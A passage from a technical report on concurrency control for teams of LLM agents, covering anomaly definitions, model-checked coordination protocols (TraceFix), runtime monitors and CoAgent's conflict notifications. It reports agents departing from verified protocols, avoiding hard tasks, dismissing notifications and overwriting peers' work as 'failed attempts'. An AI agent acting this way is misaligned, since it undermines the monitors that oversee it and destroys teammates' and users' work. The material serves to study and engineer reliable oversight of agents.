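A *phantom tool* is a tool that an agent plans to use but that is gone by the time the agent commits. The record lists the tools available at planning and at commit, and an operation has this anomaly if its planned tool is on the first list but not on the second. In the smallest example, agent 1 sees tools t₁ and t₂ and plans to call t₁, someone removes t₁, and agent 1 commits when only t₂ is left. The formula does not cover tools whose parameters have changed.

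A *causal cascade* occurs when an operation stays in effect after the system aborts another operation it relied on. Each operation's record also needs an abort flag and the set of earlier operations whose writes it used, directly or indirectly. This set plays a role similar to a vector clock. The anomaly exists if operation j wasn't aborted but its set contains an aborted operation p. Two operations are enough to produce it. For example, p writes a plan, j reads it and commits a result, and the system then aborts p but leaves j's result in place.

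Ordinary logs often lack those two fields, so Khan's log detector tests a broader condition. It flags an operation that read a non-empty value if no surviving operation in the log had already written that value to that item. The detector gives a false alarm whenever an agent reads a value that was there before logging began. Logging the initial values as writes removes these alarms.

Khan's argument that the broader condition covers every real cascade holds only if written values are distinct. Suppose a surviving operation wrote "approved" to an item, another changed it to "pending", and p changed it back to "approved" before j read it. If the system then aborts p, the first write still accounts for the value j read, so the detector misses the cascade.

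*Tool-effect reordering* can occur with only one agent. The record keeps the order in which the agent issued its writes and the order in which they took effect. The anomaly exists if both orders contain the same writes in a different sequence. For example, an agent writes to c₁ and then c₂, but c₂ changes first. This definition also flags independent writes whose order makes no difference. Khan reproduced tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework.

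Khan's five consistency levels exclude these anomalies one at a time. L0 allows all four, L1 excludes stale generation, L2 also excludes causal cascades, L3 also excludes reordering, and L4 also excludes phantom tools. Khan chose this order from 24 possible ones for practical reasons. A real system may not match any level, for instance if it prevents causal cascades but not stale generation. The catalogue also names a fifth anomaly, in which two agents read different values from two copies of the same data. The levels leave it out because they are defined for a single store.

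### What the proofs cover

Khan used Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, to prove that each detector is sound and complete, meaning that for any finite log and any number of agents, it reports an anomaly exactly when its specified condition holds. For causal cascades, that condition is broader than an actual cascade, so the proof doesn't rule out reports of cascades that didn't happen.

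Khan also proved that three runtimes prevent stale generation:

- The first locks items before an agent reads them and allows each item only one holder.
- The second uses serializable snapshot isolation and checks every operation's reads at commit, even if the operation writes nothing.
- The third uses ordinary snapshot isolation and skips that check for operations without writes. Its proof holds only if every operation writes something.

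All three reach L1. For the higher levels, Khan verified separate runtime models and wrote executable versions of them. At L2, aborting an operation also aborts everything that relied on it. At L3, the runtime delays each effect until all earlier ones are complete. At L4, the runtime either checks before committing that the planned tool is unchanged or uses the version the agent originally saw. The second option helps only if that version still works.

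Khan ran the L2 version on 600 sessions with real models, in which one agent wrote a plan, a second acted on it and a third decided whether to retract it. The third agent retracted 120 plans. Without the L2 rule, every retraction left behind a result that relied on the retracted plan, and with the rule none did. This follows directly from the rule, so the test mainly shows that the runtime works with real model output. Khan also tested the L3 ordering rule on batches of tool calls from real models, with simulated tool effects, but tested the L4 version only on scripted schedules.

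The model checker TLC found the small examples by searching systems with at most two agents, two items and four operations. An anomaly in one of these systems also exists in larger ones, because adding idle agents doesn't remove it. If the search finds no anomaly, larger systems may still have one.

The Verus proofs don't have these size limits, but they depend on Verus, its solver and its standard library being correct. Khan also assumes two facts about how the proofs encode text as numbers and three about Rust's locks, including that acquiring and releasing them works as the model describes. The proofs treat starting or committing an operation as a single step and rely on the locks to make this true when several threads run at once.

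The proofs don't cover the roughly 200 lines of Python that produced the logs in Khan's experiments. If an agent changes a file through a shell command that the harness doesn't record as a write, the detector can correctly report that the log contains no anomaly even though one occurred during the run.

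## The case for model checking the coordination protocol

Log checkers examine only runs that have already happened, so they may miss failures that need a rare combination of events, such as a reviewer rejecting one draft just after another agent has finished its work. A team can complete many runs before such a failure occurs. A model checker searches possible runs in advance. Xia and colleagues propose writing a team's coordination rules as a small program, checking every possible run of it, and repairing it before any agent starts work.

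### Replacing the language model with a free choice

Model checking requires knowing which steps can follow each state. This is hard to work out from a language model's policy, because the next action depends on the whole context and on billions of numerical weights. The analysis is hard even for much simpler neural networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies agents built from feed-forward ReLU networks, a basic kind, in environments that can respond in more than one way. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state.

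Leaving the neural network out of the model avoids this problem. Wherever an agent has to decide something, the model contains a *nondeterministic choice*, which is a list of permitted actions, any of which the agent might take. The checker explores all of them. If the model includes every run that the real agents can produce, a safety property that holds in every run of the model also holds in every real run. This doesn't depend on the prompt or on how the language model samples its words. The result still applies after a switch to another language model, provided that the new agent's actions are also on the list.

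In the example of the account that holds 100, with bills of 60 and 70, suppose the agents have the tools `get_balance` and `pay(n)`. The model lets each agent read the balance and then pay or decline, whatever the balance is. The checker will find an overdraft even when the agents run one after the other, because A can pay 60 and B can then read 40 and still pay 70. If the agents instead have `withdraw(n)`, which rejects any withdrawal larger than the balance, they can't overdraw the account, whatever they choose and in whatever order they act.

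The overdraft with `pay(n)` may be a false alarm, since an agent that follows its instructions would decline after reading 40. A developer can remove the alarm by deleting the branch in which B pays anyway, but the proof then holds only for agents that obey that instruction. A free choice also has no probabilities attached, so a developer who wants to estimate how likely a bad branch is needs probabilistic model checking.

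### Merging interleavings into states

A checker doesn't have to go through the interleavings one by one, because different orders often lead to the same state. Whether A or B reads the balance first, both end up holding the value 100, and the same things can happen afterwards. The checker stores each state it reaches and explores it only once. If a state depends only on how far each agent has got, the 20 interleavings of two agents with three steps each pass through 4 × 4 = 16 states, and the 5.6 trillion interleavings of three agents with ten steps each pass through 11³ = 1,331. (Stateless model checking re-runs the program instead of storing its states.)

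Merging also lets the checker handle loops. A reviewer may send a draft back any number of times, but if the second round returns the team to a state the checker has already explored, the checker doesn't explore it again. A finite search can therefore cover an unlimited number of rounds, provided that the model's state doesn't include a count of them.

The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Seven agents with ten steps each have 11⁷ combinations of positions, or about 19 million, and every lock, message queue and free choice can multiply that number. This growth is called *state explosion*. But the team never reaches many of these combinations, because an agent waiting for a lock or a message can't move ahead of the others.

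### From a task description to a checked protocol

Xia and colleagues' TraceFix system starts from a plain-language task description. A language model first writes a *topology*, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels they use to send messages. Each channel runs in one direction, delivers messages in order and accepts only a fixed set of labels, such as `submit` or `revise`. An ordinary program then checks the topology for mistakes, such as a channel that leads to an undeclared agent.

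The language model then writes one process for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles pseudocode. A process consists of labelled steps that send or receive messages and acquire or release locks. Free choices appear as `either`/`or` branches. A reviewer's decision looks roughly like this:

```
receive(draft);
either
    send("accept");
or
    send("revise");
end either;
```

A translator turns the PlusCal into TLA+, a language that Lamport designed for describing a system as states and the steps between them. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, searches outward from the starting state. In TraceFix it looks mainly for violations of four properties:

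- Two agents never hold the same lock at once.
- The team never reaches a deadlock.
- No lock remains taken after the agents have finished.
- No message remains unread after all the agents have finished.

TraceFix normally allows at most three waiting messages per channel to keep the search finite. TLC reports a fourth as a violation instead of silently ignoring runs that need a longer queue, so a protocol that passes never exceeds the limit.

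When TLC finds a violation, it returns a trace of the steps that led to it. TraceFix passes this trace to the language model, which edits the PlusCal processes but not the topology. TLC then checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until TLC finds no violation.

One of the benchmark tasks is to produce a large survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer accepts sections or sends them back, and an editor-in-chief assembles the paper. The topology has 7 agents, 6 locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock in the first version, with a trace of 97 steps. In that version, the data analyst handles one request from each researcher and then ends. If the reviewer later sends researcher D's section back, D asks the analyst for new figures, and the team gets stuck:

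| Agent | Waits for | From |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher D | New figures | Data analyst, which has ended |
| Reviewer | The revised section | Researcher D |
| Editor-in-chief | Final approval of the section | Reviewer |

A test run in which the reviewer accepts every first draft would never show this fault. TLC found it because it explored both of the reviewer's choices at every point. The first repair made the analyst wait until each researcher had reported being done, instead of counting requests. The reviewer could also end too early, and a second repair fixed that the same way. TLC then searched 7.7 million distinct states and found no violation.

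### Results on 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, including software releases, drug discovery and semiconductor manufacturing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol for each task, and 30 of the 48 (62.5 percent) passed TLC at the first attempt. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs, and only one needed four. Of the 16 easy tasks, 14 passed at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 16 hard ones.

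Locks caused less trouble than messages. All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, including one with seven agents that each needed two locks, because the language model applied the standard remedy of taking locks in a fixed order. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. In six of them, as in the survey task, a central agent ended before another had finished retrying. In seven, an agent chose one message to wait for before checking which had arrived. The repair for these seven cases was to make the choice and the check a single atomic step.

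Passing TLC shows that a protocol is free of these faults, but not that agents will follow it. TraceFix copies each verified process word for word into the agent's system prompt. While the agents run, a monitor checks every send, receive, acquire and release against the topology and rejects any that use an undeclared channel, lock or label.

Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others in 3,456 simulated runs, using two small models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and making some tool calls fail on purpose. In the "prompt only" arrangement, agents had the protocol in their prompts but no topology monitor. In the "mediator" arrangement, a separate program handled all locks and messages. In the "chat only" arrangement, agents shared a chat room but had no locks or channels. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement.

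| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a *livelock*, agents keep acting but make no progress. The gap between the first two rows measures the monitor's effect, because both groups had the protocol in their prompts. The chat-only result is weaker evidence for verification, since those agents lacked locks as well as a verified protocol. When agents used the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two arrangements.

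Unlike these comparisons, an experiment by Xia and colleagues isolates the effect of the model checking itself. They ran 15 tasks under the same monitor with two versions of a protocol, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. Across 270 runs, deadlocks and livelocks fell from 31.1 percent with the failed version to 14.1 percent with the one that passed, and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 percent. The difference was smallest when no tool calls failed, which makes sense because failures send agents into the retry branches that designers tend to overlook.

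A protocol that can deadlock may do so rarely. In one task, the faulty version let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let a test runner hold the build server while waiting for the repository. Neither this version nor the repaired one deadlocked in nine runs. But when two tool calls failed, the faulty version met 70.8 percent of its objectives on average, while the repaired one met all of them.

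Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average, and the team can reuse the protocol. Each run then cost about $0.19 and took 93 seconds. A single agent doing the same work in sequence cost about $0.10 and took roughly 304 seconds.

### When agents depart from the protocol

The agents still deadlocked or livelocked in 8.8 percent of monitored runs, even though every protocol had passed TLC. Xia and colleagues attribute this to agents taking steps in the wrong order. Suppose the protocol requires every agent to take the repository lock before the build-server lock. A developer takes the repository lock, but a test runner takes the build-server lock first. The monitor accepts both calls because both locks are in the topology. Each agent then waits for the other. No run of the verified protocol contains this state, so in terms of the earlier argument, R is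 no longer a subset of M.

This may not explain the whole 8.8 percent, because that figure includes livelocks. TLC didn't check for livelocks, so a team might reach one while following the protocol exactly.

As a remedy, Xia and colleagues propose giving the monitor a *program counter* for each agent, but they haven't built this. The counter would record which step of the verified process the agent has reached, and the monitor would reject any coordination call that isn't a permitted next step. The monitor would then accept only sequences of calls that TLC had explored. An agent could still stop acting while holding a lock and leave the others waiting.

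Stricter control could also make agents less able to recover from surprises. The mediator had the lowest deadlock rate but met every objective in only 44.7 percent of runs, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Program counters would leave agents free in their other tool calls, so they might hinder recovery less, but that needs testing.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a framework that prevents language models from skipping messages or sending them out of turn. A developer writes one workflow for the whole team, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent. These programs send and receive all the messages, and they call the language model only for a result, such as a plan or a yes-or-no decision.

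One agent makes each decision in the workflow, and its program sends a control message to the other agents that need to know which branch to take. In a survey-paper workflow written this way, the analyst would learn after each round whether there would be another, so it couldn't leave early.

Bollig and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that the derived programs never deadlock, so a state search is unnecessary. The guarantee still applies when a language model writes the workflow at run time, provided the workflow passes a type check. The proof covers only the exchange of messages, not the quality of the model's answers, the results of tools or the success of the task. ZipperGen also treats each tool call as a single step with unknown contents, so the proof can't rule out an overdraft or a deadlock between two tools that wait for each other's locks.

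### What the checked properties leave out

Agents that follow a TraceFix protocol exactly can still produce a wrong result, because the four properties cover locks and messages, not the data that the locks protect. For example, a protocol that locks the account separately for each read and each payment satisfies all four properties and passes race detectors, but the agents can still pay out 130 from the account. To catch this error, someone would have to add the balance to the model and the rule against overdrafts to the properties.

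TLC also doesn't check whether the protocol suits the task. It can confirm that a reviewer sends either `accept` or `revise`, but not that the reviewer accepts only good drafts. Translating ordinary language into a formal description is a known weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o turned task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was well formed in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 percent. GPT-4o is an old model and planning problems aren't coordination protocols, so these rates may not carry over to TraceFix. But if the translation is wrong, TLC can still report no violations.

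Xia and colleagues chose not to check liveness. If a reviewer can answer `revise` every time, the model contains a run in which the paper is never finished, so a check for guaranteed completion would fail. They consider such loops legitimate because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft.

### Checking workflow graphs and recorded traces

TraceFix requires a new protocol for each task, but many developers already describe their agents' work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted transition. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts these graphs from four frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and checks them before the agents run.

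Some of Agentproof's checks use only the shape of the graph. The tool looks for steps that lead nowhere and loops with no path to an exit, and it can check that every path to a sensitive tool passes through human approval. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A monitor would miss this unless an ordinary email arrived during testing, but Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

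Agentproof turns each rule about order into a small automaton that tracks the relevant past events, then searches all reachable combinations of a graph node and an automaton state. The search treats every branch as possible, as `either`/`or` does in PlusCal, so it misses no violation of the rule on any path of the extracted graph but can flag paths that the agents would never take. Xavier and colleagues call such a search sound, whereas this report calls it complete but not sound.

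The rule language can require one event to follow another, but it has no operator for looking back at earlier events. The example rule for software releases requires an approval *after* the deployment. A developer who wants approval beforehand would need the separate check for human approval on every path.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five and a missing human approval step in ten. These results show that the tool can detect such defects, but they don't measure how common the defects are. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

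That speed comes from solving an easier problem than TraceFix does. A path in Agentproof visits one node at a time. When a workflow splits into parallel branches, the search follows each branch but doesn't explore how their steps can interleave. If agents A and B read and pay on parallel branches, no path has both agents reading before either pays, so Agentproof can't find the overdraft.

*AgentVerify* (2026) also treats the language model as a free choice, which it calls a non-deterministic oracle, inside a finite model of the agent's control flow. It provides 23 rule templates in *temporal logic*, a notation for making statements about sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One template requires an agent to hold a lock whenever it writes to shared memory.

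The main experiment, however, checked recordings of an agent's runs against the rules instead of searching the free choices. Across 15 artificial scenarios, this detected violations with 86.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for simple checks before and after each action, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A version that checked rules while the agent was running scored only 6.7 percent, because many violations unfolded over more steps than its rules covered. The results therefore concern checking logs and don't show that model checking can protect a team in advance.

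### How far the method scales

Dantas and colleagues conclude that formally verified agent systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the 38 studies they reviewed demonstrates model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. Static methods also need a finite graph before the run starts, but most deployed agents decide their next steps as they go. The evidence is thin, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, usually because a claim rests on a single study in a narrow setting.

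Adding agents makes model checking harder in principle. For one agent, the time needed to check properties in a standard temporal logic grows polynomially with the size of its model. For several concurrent agents, the same task is *PSPACE-complete* in the size of their separate models, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in every case. Dantas and colleagues found that both multi-agent verification studies in their review, including *AgentVerify*, avoided this difficulty by reducing the whole system to a single sequential model.

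TraceFix, which isn't among the 38 studies, models several concurrent agents, and its 97-step deadlock trace is well beyond 30 actions. It can handle this scale because it models only coordination. A researcher may make dozens of tool calls while writing a section, but the model contains just the locks and messages around that work. The verified protocols ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, and TLC checked each in under a minute. Xia and colleagues say that checking time doesn't track the number of states, but the three slowest checks, at 45 to 57 seconds, all involved seven agents and more than two million states.

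TLC ran out of time on some hard tasks before they passed. Five of the 29 repairs addressed these timeouts by allowing fewer waiting messages or simplifying how the model handled retries. The simulated agents kept the original retry behaviour, so the proof no longer covered everything they could do. In the paired experiment, verification helped less consistently on these tasks than on those where it had removed a deadlock.

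Xia and colleagues later re-checked five hard tasks with 16 to 21 channels each, allowing three, five and then seven waiting messages per channel. Four passed at every setting. The fifth, a manufacturing task with seven agents, exceeded the five-minute time limit at all three settings, which suggests that it had passed the original check only with fewer waiting messages allowed or a simplified model.

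## The case for letting agents repair conflicts themselves

A verified protocol fixes the locks and messages before the agents start, but many teams have no such protocol because their agents work out what to read and change as they go. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent for these teams. When two ordinary database transactions conflict, the database makes one of them wait or start again, because the program inside a transaction can't tell whether the conflict matters or repair its own work. Lyu and colleagues argue that a language model can often do both. If an agent has read a file and another agent then appends a line to it, the first agent can ignore the change if its plan still holds, or redo only the steps that relied on the old value if it doesn't. CoAgent therefore notifies the agent of the conflict and lets it choose the remedy.

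### A canary built on a bad image

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the problem on a live cluster that runs Kubernetes, a system for managing applications across servers. A Kubernetes *deployment* specifies the *image*, or packaged program, that an application runs. A faulty update has left three deployments, `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`, on a bad image. Agent A must find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B must prepare a *canary* for `geo`, which is a second deployment that will receive a small share of real traffic at the next release. The canary must use the same image as `geo`.

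| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments | A plans to repair three |
| 4.5 s | B reads the image of `geo` | B's context holds the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates `geo-canary` | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs its three deployments | `geo` has the good image, the canary still has the bad one |

Both agents report success. A's closing check lists the canary, but A judges it outside the incident. No copies of the canary are running yet, so nothing fails until the release sends it traffic.

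Neither serial order produces this outcome. If A runs first, B copies the repaired image. If B runs first, A finds the canary as a fourth faulty deployment and repairs it. The precedence graph has a cycle because B read `geo` before A changed it, and A listed the deployments before B added one. Dividing the writes between the agents would not have helped, because they never wrote to the same object. A changed only existing deployments, and B only created a new one.

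### Waiting, restarting and repairing

Lyu and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks under several methods.

| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Good |
| No concurrency control | 31.8 s | Bad |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 63.7 s | Good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good |

With two-phase locking, both agents took shared locks while they surveyed the cluster. A's lock on the list of deployments then stopped B from adding the canary, and B's lock on `geo` stopped A from repairing it. The system broke the deadlock by aborting B, which lost its first attempt and spent about 21 seconds suspended.

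Optimistic control let both agents run to the end. B had started by surveying the whole cluster, so its read set included all three deployments that A repaired, and B failed the check at commit. B discarded about 32 seconds of work and started again, although only one value it had used was wrong.

Under CoAgent, the run began as it had without any control. When A wrote the good image to `geo`, the software between the agents and the cluster sent B the name of the changed object and its new value. B read `geo` again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one call. The repair took 6.4 seconds from A's write, compared with about 29 seconds for the restart under optimistic control. Across ten pairs of conflicting tasks, CoAgent kept most of the speed of uncoordinated agents.

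A second difficulty with the classical methods is that optimistic control requires keeping a transaction's writes private until commit, and two-phase locking requires rolling them back after a deadlock. A live cluster has no private copy, and an agent must run a command to see what it does. CoAgent lets writes take effect immediately, but first registers an *inverse* for each one, an action that restores the earlier state. The locking method in the comparison used these inverses to undo B's writes.

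### Why notifying everyone can loop forever

The simplest version of this idea would notify every agent whose reading is out of date. Lyu and colleagues show that such a system may never stop, for example when x and y both start at 16, one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x.

| Stage | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| Both agents read 16 and write | 8 | 8 |
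| Both receive notifications and correct their writes | 4 | 4 |
| Both receive notifications again | 2 | 2 |

Each correction makes the other agent's work out of date, so both agents keep halving. But the tasks are easy to finish in sequence. The result is x = 8 and y = 4 if the first agent starts, or x = 4 and y = 8 if the second does.

CoAgent prevents the loop by giving each agent a fixed rank at launch. The ranks set the serial order that the run must match, and notifications go only from lower-ranked agents to higher-ranked ones. If the first agent has the lower rank, it sets x to 8 and receives no notification about y. The second agent, which had set y to 8, receives a notification that x is now 8, changes y to 4 and stops.

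The same reasoning covers larger teams. The lowest-ranked agent receives no notifications, so it finishes as it would alone. Once it has finished, the next agent receives no more notifications and can finish too, and so on up the ranks. The argument assumes that each agent makes only finitely many writes when it receives no notifications.

### The three rules

For each object, CoAgent keeps a list of writes, sorted by the rank of the agent that made them. The protocol has three rules aimed at maintaining one invariant: once every agent has finished and no notification is waiting, the object's value must equal the result of applying the listed writes in rank order.

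The first rule is that an agent of rank r reads the value produced by writes of rank r or lower. In the halving example, if the first agent reads y after the second has changed it to 8, CoAgent still returns 16. For files, CoAgent can keep a copy after every write and run the read on the right copy. For state such as a list of running programs, it can record the output of the listing command after each write. An arbitrary database query needs the live database, so CoAgent first undoes the higher-ranked writes, which means that even a read can disturb another agent's work.

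The second rule applies writes in place as soon as they arrive, and reorders them if they arrive too late. How it does so depends on the kind of write:

- A *blind write* sets a value without regard to what was there. If a higher-ranked agent has already set a label to "blue" and a lower-ranked one now sets it to "red", the label should end up "blue". CoAgent records the late write in the list but doesn't apply it.
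- A *read-modify-write* builds on the existing value. Suppose a counter holds 10, a higher-ranked agent doubles it to 20, and a lower-ranked agent then adds 5. Applying the addition directly gives 25, but in rank order the result is (10 + 5) × 2 = 30. CoAgent undoes the doubling, adds 5 to get 15, and then the doubling has to happen again.

According to the overview in *CoAgent*, the software reapplies such writes itself. But according to the paper's later description of the implementation, when the software undoes a write that needs the live object, it notifies the agent that made the write, and the agent decides whether to repeat it. If a write has no inverse, CoAgent holds it back until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

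Under the third rule, when an agent writes to an object that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notification with the new value to the reader's context before its next turn. The reader may keep, change or withdraw the work it based on the old value. If the reader had already finished, the notification reopens its task.

In the canary run, the notification went from A to B, so A had the lower rank. A's list of deployments correctly omitted the canary, because B hadn't created it yet in the chosen serial order. Only B's reading of `geo` needed repair.

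### From the rules to a serial order

A CoAgent run contains notifications and writes that the system later undid, neither of which appears in a standard history of transactions. To prove the run correct, Lyu and colleagues therefore construct an imaginary history in which every read and write takes effect exactly once, at its agent's rank, and every read returns the value that the completed list of writes gives for that rank. The proof sketch has two steps:

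1. The real run behaves like the imaginary one. The writes match because the protocol maintains its invariant. The reads match because a notified agent changes whatever depended on the old value, and so ends up acting as if it had read the new value from the start.
2. The imaginary history is serializable. Every dependency in it points from a lower-ranked agent to a higher-ranked one, so the precedence graph has no cycle, and the ranks give a serial order.

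Lyu and colleagues call the combined property *notified serializability*. It applies once the whole team is quiet. Before then, a person or program checking the cluster may see the canary running the bad image.

Whether the broken import in `main.py` gets fixed depends on the agents' ranks. If agent A, which writes the import, ranks higher than agent B, which renames the function, CoAgent notifies A of the new name and A can fix its import. If A ranks lower, CoAgent doesn't notify it. CoAgent doesn't notify B either, because B never read `main.py`, so the import stays broken.

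### What the proof assumes about agents

The proof rests on three assumptions.

Each agent must be able to succeed when it runs alone from a suitable starting state. The tasks must also work in every serial order, so that whichever agent goes first leaves the next one a state it can work with. Lyu and colleagues would treat the broken import as a badly specified task rather than a concurrency failure.

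The second assumption is that agents follow the mechanical rules. They must act on shared state only through registered tools, and each tool call must stay within its *footprint*, the items it is declared to read and write. They must also read any notification before they act again. Software can enforce much of this, because every tool call passes through CoAgent and each notification goes straight into the agent's context.

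The third assumption is that a notified agent repairs its work correctly. It has to recognise whether the change undermines something its plan relies on and, if so, correct exactly the operations that depended on the old value. An agent can fail by dismissing a real conflict, by repairing only part of the damage or by changing work that was sound.

One of the theorem's conditions is that a language model judges correctly whether a notification affects its plan. Khan's proofs and Xia and colleagues' result also have conditions, but a developer can test a lock, and a monitor can reject a call that breaks a protocol. To catch a wrongly dismissed notification, a monitor would have to determine what the agent's plan relied on, which the agent itself got wrong. The proof gives no probability for this error, so the strength of the guarantee in practice depends on a measured error rate.

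Lyu and colleagues tested notification with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, running each of ten pairs of tasks they had designed to conflict ten times. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged the relevance of a notification, and the final state was wrong. Without concurrency control, only 13 percent of trials ended correctly, so notification prevented most of the failures. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes.

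Five errors in 100 trials gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 11 percent, but they repeated the same ten situations, so the range could be wider. The trials also involved only two agents at a time. If each notification had an independent 5 percent chance of being misjudged, a run with 20 notifications would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one error.

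Some protections remain even when an agent misjudges. If B had dismissed the notification about `geo`, the canary would have kept the bad image, but A's repairs would have survived. The rules on write order don't require agents to recognise stale readings, except where CoAgent leaves it to an agent to repeat an undone write.

Suppose A and B have bills of 60 and 70 to pay from the account that holds 100, A has the lower rank, and the payment tool has no inverse. CoAgent holds back B's payment until A has finished, and tells B that the balance is now 40. B can then use its judgement and decline to pay 70, which keeps the account safe, but it could also misjudge and overdraw the account. The `withdraw(n)` tool checks the balance itself, so the account would be safe even if B tried to pay.

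Yang and colleagues object to relying on a model's ability in this way. They argue that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights, and that the data needed to train models to be reliably aware of concurrency doesn't exist. CoAgent narrows the problem by having ordinary software decide whom to notify and in what order writes apply, but their objection still applies to how the agent judges a notification.

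### An agent that builds the tools

CoAgent has to identify which objects each call reads and writes, but coding agents do much of their work through a command line, where one short command can change almost anything. A command's arguments also don't show all its effects. For example, a Kubernetes command may cause the cluster to make further changes automatically.

Lyu and colleagues have a second agent, the *ToolSmith*, declare footprints. It is allowed to read anything in the target system but not to change it, so its exploration can't invalidate what other agents have read. When a working agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, it sends the ToolSmith a description or the command it wants to run. The ToolSmith returns a tool that declares what the command reads and writes.

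Each tool that writes has three parts. The first saves whatever is needed to undo the change, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, the first part must copy the tables and their contents before the deletion, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

In a test on 71 tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in cloud systems, the ToolSmith started with no tools and built 25, half of them by the end of the first 13 tasks. Thirteen of the tools only read the system. The other 12 changed it, and the ToolSmith found a working inverse for each. Agents with these tools passed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used the command line directly. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the guidance the tools provided. For instance, a tool that lists the ports of each service can prompt an agent to compare them.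 The result is therefore stronger evidence about finding faults than about preventing conflicts.

Because of the ToolSmith, the second assumption also depends on a model's judgement. If the ToolSmith leaves out an object that a command changes indirectly, CoAgent sends no notification about that object, so even an agent with perfect judgement has nothing to act on.

### How agents respond to news of a change

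Some developers who run large teams of coding agents report that the agents handle conflicts well. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, with hundreds of agents on one project. The developers first tried locks, but agents held them too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents produced only as much as two or three. Optimistic control was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks. The developers later assigned tasks through planning agents and removed a separate role for resolving conflicts, because the working agents could already do it. Anthropic likewise reports that its parallel Claude agents often meet merge conflicts and resolve them. These accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and they concern conflicts in which git, the version-control system, marks the lines that clash, whereas nothing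 in the cluster marked the canary as wrong.

Controlled studies are less encouraging. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate requests that called for incompatible edits to the same code, although one implementation could satisfy both. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 62 percent of cases when given both requests. Two agents working in parallel succeeded in 16 percent when neither knew of the other, and in 20 percent when they could exchange messages through a shared file. Part of the trouble was that, in runs with messaging, agents left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. CoAgent avoids this by putting each notification into the agent's context.

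Delivering a message promptly doesn't ensure that an agent takes it into account. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added every message to the recipient's next prompt. They reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42 percent of them to an agent that had clearly heard what its partner was doing but acted as though the partner wasn't doing it. That share of failures isn't comparable with the five errors in 100 trials, and the study used older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes models distrust claims they can't check. Their agents worked in separate copies of the code, whereas CoAgent's agents can check a notification by reading the object again, as B did with `geo`.

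A model may also doubt a correction because it contradicts what it read earlier. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted updates to maths and programming problems while models were still reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 60 percent when the update came late, and models often returned to the original problem statement. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying it had verified the update, fixed this on two easier maths benchmarks and helped on harder tasks. Most of the models were small, and CoAgent waits for the agent's next turn instead of interrupting its reasoning. Still, the result suggests that a notification's wording can affect whether an agent acts on it.

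An agent may believe a notification and still respond badly to it. When Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns on the same code, one agent overwrote the other's work in 15 percent of handovers. Showing the agents the history of each other's edits raised that share to 30 percent. The agents often compared a peer's edit with their own instructions, judged it a failed attempt, and replaced it. A notification that names another agent's change could prompt the same reaction.

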